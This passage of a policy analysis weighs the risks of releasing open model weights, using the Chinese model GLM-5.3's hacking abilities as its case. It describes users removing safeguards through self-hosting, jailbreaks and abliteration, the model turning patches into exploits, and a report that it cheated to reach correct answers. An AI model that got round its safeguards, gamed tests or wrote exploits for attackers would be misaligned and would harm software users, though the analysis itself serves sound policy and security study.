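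An uncensored language model has many possible uses, but a tool for making nude pictures of a named politician has hardly any innocent ones, and its victim is known before anyone uses it. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez spoke in 2024 about how seeing deepfake pornography of herself affected her. Transformer found a tool on Hugging Face for making such images of her, but does not identify the model that produced the ones she saw.

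There is also some direct evidence of demand. For AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), investigators set up their own image-editing pages on Hugging Face and monitored visitors' requests. Sexual requests made up 73% of the total, and 83% of those (about 61% of all requests) sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. AI Forensics also reports that 6.7% targeted a minor. These figures cover attempts by people who chose to try an unfamiliar image editor, so they do not describe users of image models in general. The visitors also did not need to alter or download a model themselves.

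## The arguments over releasing model weights

The case for restricting open-weight releases depends on four claims all being true: a developer can't take weights back, users can remove the safeguards, the released abilities add real danger to what attackers could already do, and a restriction would keep those abilities from attackers. Hardly anyone disputes the first two. People disagree about how much danger a release adds and whether any government could prevent it.

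GLM-5.3, developed by the Beijing company Z.ai (also called Zhipu), has become the test case for releasing model weights. When Z.ai announced the model in August 2026, it warned that it would hold back the weights for two weeks because GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai then released all 320 billion parameters under an MIT licence, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports.

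### Nobody can recall the weights

A developer that releases weights permanently loses the ability to detect misuse, repair safeguards, choose its users and withdraw the model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) makes this point in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and calls the resulting risk "persistent and irreversible".

Permanence is also part of the appeal of open weights. AISI counts it as a benefit that no provider can change or retire a model its users depend on. By contrast, models that customers have fine-tuned through OpenAI will stop working when OpenAI retires the base models. Users of open weights can also run a model privately, adapt it and study its internals, which some safety research requires.

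The danger from any one model may also fade. Once a software maintainer fixes a flaw and users install the fix, a model can no longer exploit that flaw against them. But many organisations install fixes late or never, and people keep improving an open-weight model after its release by fine-tuning it and building better tools around it. The irreversibility of a release is a reason for caution in proportion to the harm the model could do, so it can't by itself settle whether to release the weights.

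### Users can remove the safeguards

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, in July. GLM-5.2 looked more resistant to jailbreaks than other Chinese open-weight models, but CAISI added that people who host such a model themselves can bypass its safeguards, however robust they are.

Defenders of open weights answer that closed models can be jailbroken too. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, compared the open-weight GLM-5.3 with Anthropic's closed Claude models. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic chose the techniques and was testing its own product, so the Claude result deserves some suspicion. Still, Anthropic could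 respond to a technique that worked, while Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, can't repair copies that people have already downloaded.

*Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model refused none of the offensive tasks in tests by the security firm Irregular, which used the weights as Z.ai released them, without any changes to remove refusals. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) lists three protections that Z.ai had described: screening of risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Anyone who downloads the weights can skip the screening and monitoring, and the training had no visible effect in Irregular's tests.

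Under a definition of diversion that requires some change to the model, a criminal who runs an unmodified copy of GLM-5.3 is misusing it but not diverting it. Altered copies may also exist. Le Fil IA (2026), a French news site, mentions unrestricted versions in circulation, but AI agents wrote the article and no human read it before publication. For hacking, such versions would add little to what the official model can already do.

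### How much danger a release adds

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to what people could already do with other models and tools, so any estimate depends on which alternatives are used for comparison. Anthropic gives Claude Mythos Preview, its own hacking-capable model, only to selected organisations. If GLM-5.3 is nearly as good, its release makes those abilities available to everyone Anthropic turned away. The added risk looks smaller when GLM-5.3 is compared with other open-weight models. CAISI found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had already overtaken GLM-5.2 in July, scoring 32% on a test of exploit writing.

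OpenAI reported a comparison with rival open models when it released gpt-oss. Such a comparison is a reasonable basis for a single release decision but a poor general rule. If each developer only has to show that its model is no more than slightly more dangerous than the last one released, the danger can grow a great deal over many releases without any one of them looking like a large step.

Anthropic's results are the most alarming. GLM-5.3 produced a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) in 50 of 410 attempts, or 12%, and Mythos Preview did so in 56, or 14%. A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

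Anthropic has a commercial interest in this finding because it sells access to closed models, and Z.ai gives away a competing model, GLM-5.2. AISI found that GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 on tasks that both reliably solved. Anthropic would benefit if customers and governments came to regard cheap open models as dangerous. The result also vindicates its decision to restrict Mythos Preview, which it justified by predicting that other models would soon have the same abilities.

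But testers without that interest also rate GLM-5.3 highly. CAISI called it the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks to date and put it about four months behind the leading American systems, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, four months before August, so the two assessments roughly agree. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimates a lag of six to seven months, using an index from the research group Epoch AI. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026).

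AISI's own estimate of how far open models trail closed ones, four to seven months, predates GLM-5.3. It covers GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. The estimate was six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated company network, where the full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI warned that these results did not predict whether open models would match the jump that Mythos Preview made in April. If Anthropic's figures are right, GLM-5.3 matched that jump in writing exploits within months.

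Carrying out a whole attack is harder. In Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once. This was the best result the firm had recorded for an open-weight model, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a similar but not identical assessment. Simulations can also overstate a model's abilities. AISI's networks have no defenders trying to stop the attack. And when Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws planted in open-source code, the model drew on memorised code in about 80% of the successful runs the firm examined. Memory would help it less with a company's private software.

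None of this shows that anyone has come to harm. Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, replied in October in *The cyber risk discourse is broken* that no serious attack had been publicly attributed to GLM-5.3. The later findings from Irregular and Japan's institute also come from tests, not real attacks. Lambert's point counts against predictions of immediate disaster. It is weaker evidence about the longer run, because the weights had been out for only about two months and a developer has no records of how its model is used on a private computer.

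Lambert had argued earlier, according to a summary by 4o4-ai, that an attacker needs computing power and tools as well as the weights to get a model's full real-world ability. GLM-5.3 is too big for an ordinary laptop, since its weights take up about 160 gigabytes even at half a byte per parameter. But an attacker can rent a server. AISI put the cost of one long run on its simulated network at about $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. Those costs might deter an attacker with no budget, but they would not deter a ransomware gang.

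Sceptics also point out that skilled researchers can already find many of the same bugs without these models, as Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) notes. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, thinks that comparing models with experts bug by bug misses the danger. Saxe argues that no single task holds back most cybercrime, so the change would come from one criminal supervising a team of private AI agents that help with many tasks at once.

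One experiment measures something close to marginal risk. Firefox's developers publish the code of a security fix before the update reaches users, and during that gap anyone who can work backwards from the fix to the flaw can attack people who haven't yet received the update. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) used GLM-5.3 to turn such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Experts could already do this, but they are scarce and expensive, so the model mainly increases the number of people who could afford such an exploit.

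Defenders can use the same abilities. Z.ai says GLM-5.3 found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, including 1,097 of medium to high severity and some about 40 years old (SC Media, *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities*, 2026). The company also launched a service that scans code for flaws, according to a Wired story reposted by traeai. A volunteer who maintains a small project may have no access to Mythos Preview and no money for a security firm, so a free model is valuable. But the volunteer must still fix the flaws the model finds, while an attacker needs only one unfixed flaw.

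On this evidence, GLM-5.3 adds some risk in hacking, mostly by making existing techniques cheaper and available to more people. The size of the increase is unknown. These evaluations did not cover biology or fraud, so the results don't carry over to those areas.

### Whether a restriction would work

The leading open models for hacking are Chinese. A US ban on releasing weights would restrict American developers, but GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4-Pro would remain available. Attackers would lose little, while American researchers and companies would lose domestic open models and probably switch to Chinese ones.

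Tom Uren, writing for Lawfare in June, called the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". Uren wants governments to prepare, chiefly by tightening the security of government and private systems, for a world where anyone can run a model as strong as Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) adds that export controls and restricted releases could concentrate power in a few companies and US agencies, and draw money and attention away from repairing weak infrastructure.

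Supporters of restriction can reply that delay is valuable even if attackers eventually get the abilities. According to Fasano and colleagues, Anthropic's selected partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software in the months before open models caught up with it. This is a good argument for restricting the strongest closed models but a weaker one for banning open weights, because the delay came from Anthropic's control of its own model and the time its rivals needed to catch up.

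The United States may be able to lengthen that time by other means. Pukar Hamal, who runs SecurityPal AI, told Axios that China lacks the most advanced chips and the data it needs to compete at the frontier. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested Z.ai may have trained GLM-5.2 partly on the outputs of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. If so, American companies could slow their open rivals somewhat by policing their own customers. The suggestion remains unproven, and Z.ai did not respond to Axios.

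China could also act, and Z.ai's two-week delay is a small sign that Chinese developers might cooperate. A researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying the release of weights. An agreement that included China would answer the strongest objection to restriction, which a ban by one country does not.

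### Measures short of a ban

Staged release gives defenders access before everyone else. Z.ai let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 for two weeks and then published the weights. Two weeks is enough to find many bugs but hardly enough to fix them and get the updates to users. A delay of several months would help defenders more, and the model would still become open, but the developer would lose business to faster rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic instead keep their controls in place and require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting software flaws.

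Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. That looks more promising for specialised biology than for hacking, which relies heavily on the general programming skill that customers want.

Hosting platforms can make altered models harder to find. But written rules alone don't keep such models off a site, as the deepfake tools on Hugging Face showed, and enforcing the rules on one site can push the material to another.

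The three accounts that made about half of the compressed copies in 10a Labs' count are an easier target. Hugging Face could quickly reduce the supply of versions that run on ordinary computers by stopping these accounts from republishing uncensored models. The effect might not last, since the uncensored originals would remain and other volunteers could compress them. The restriction would also do nothing about GLM-5.3, because any danger from that model is already present in the version Z.ai published.

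### The law in December 2026

In July 2024 the U.S. National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president, recommended that the government monitor open-weight models for evidence of marginal risk but not restrict them yet. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued an export rule that covered the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted published weights. The department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

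A ban on publishing weights might also conflict with the constitutional protection of free speech. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel treated encryption source code as protected expression, although the court later withdrew the opinion. Programmers read source code to learn how something works. People don't read a model's hundreds of billions of weights that way, so courts might not protect them the same way.

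An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But that month, according to an October analysis in Lawfare, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. Anthropic could comply because it ran the models itself, whereas if it had published the weights, copies would have stayed in circulation.

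Transformer reported in December that Congress is considering three major proposals that would let the government block dangerous models, including one from Senator Adam Schiff that would require approval before release. A block on an open-weight model can only work before release. None of the three proposals is law, and an American regulator would have little power over a developer in Beijing.

Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer that publishes a general-purpose model's weights under a free and open-source licence does not have to give regulators and business customers some of the technical documentation that other developers must provide. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Developers of those models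 must assess and reduce the risks whether or not they release the weights.

Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, people who modify a model can become regulated developers themselves, but only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, that threshold is about 3.3 × 10^24. By a common estimate, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, so fine-tuning a model with 70 billion parameters on 10 million tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^7, or about 4 × 10^18 operations, roughly 800,000 times less than the threshold. Abliteration uses even less computing. Someone who removes a model's refusals by either method therefore takes on none of a developer's duties under this rule.
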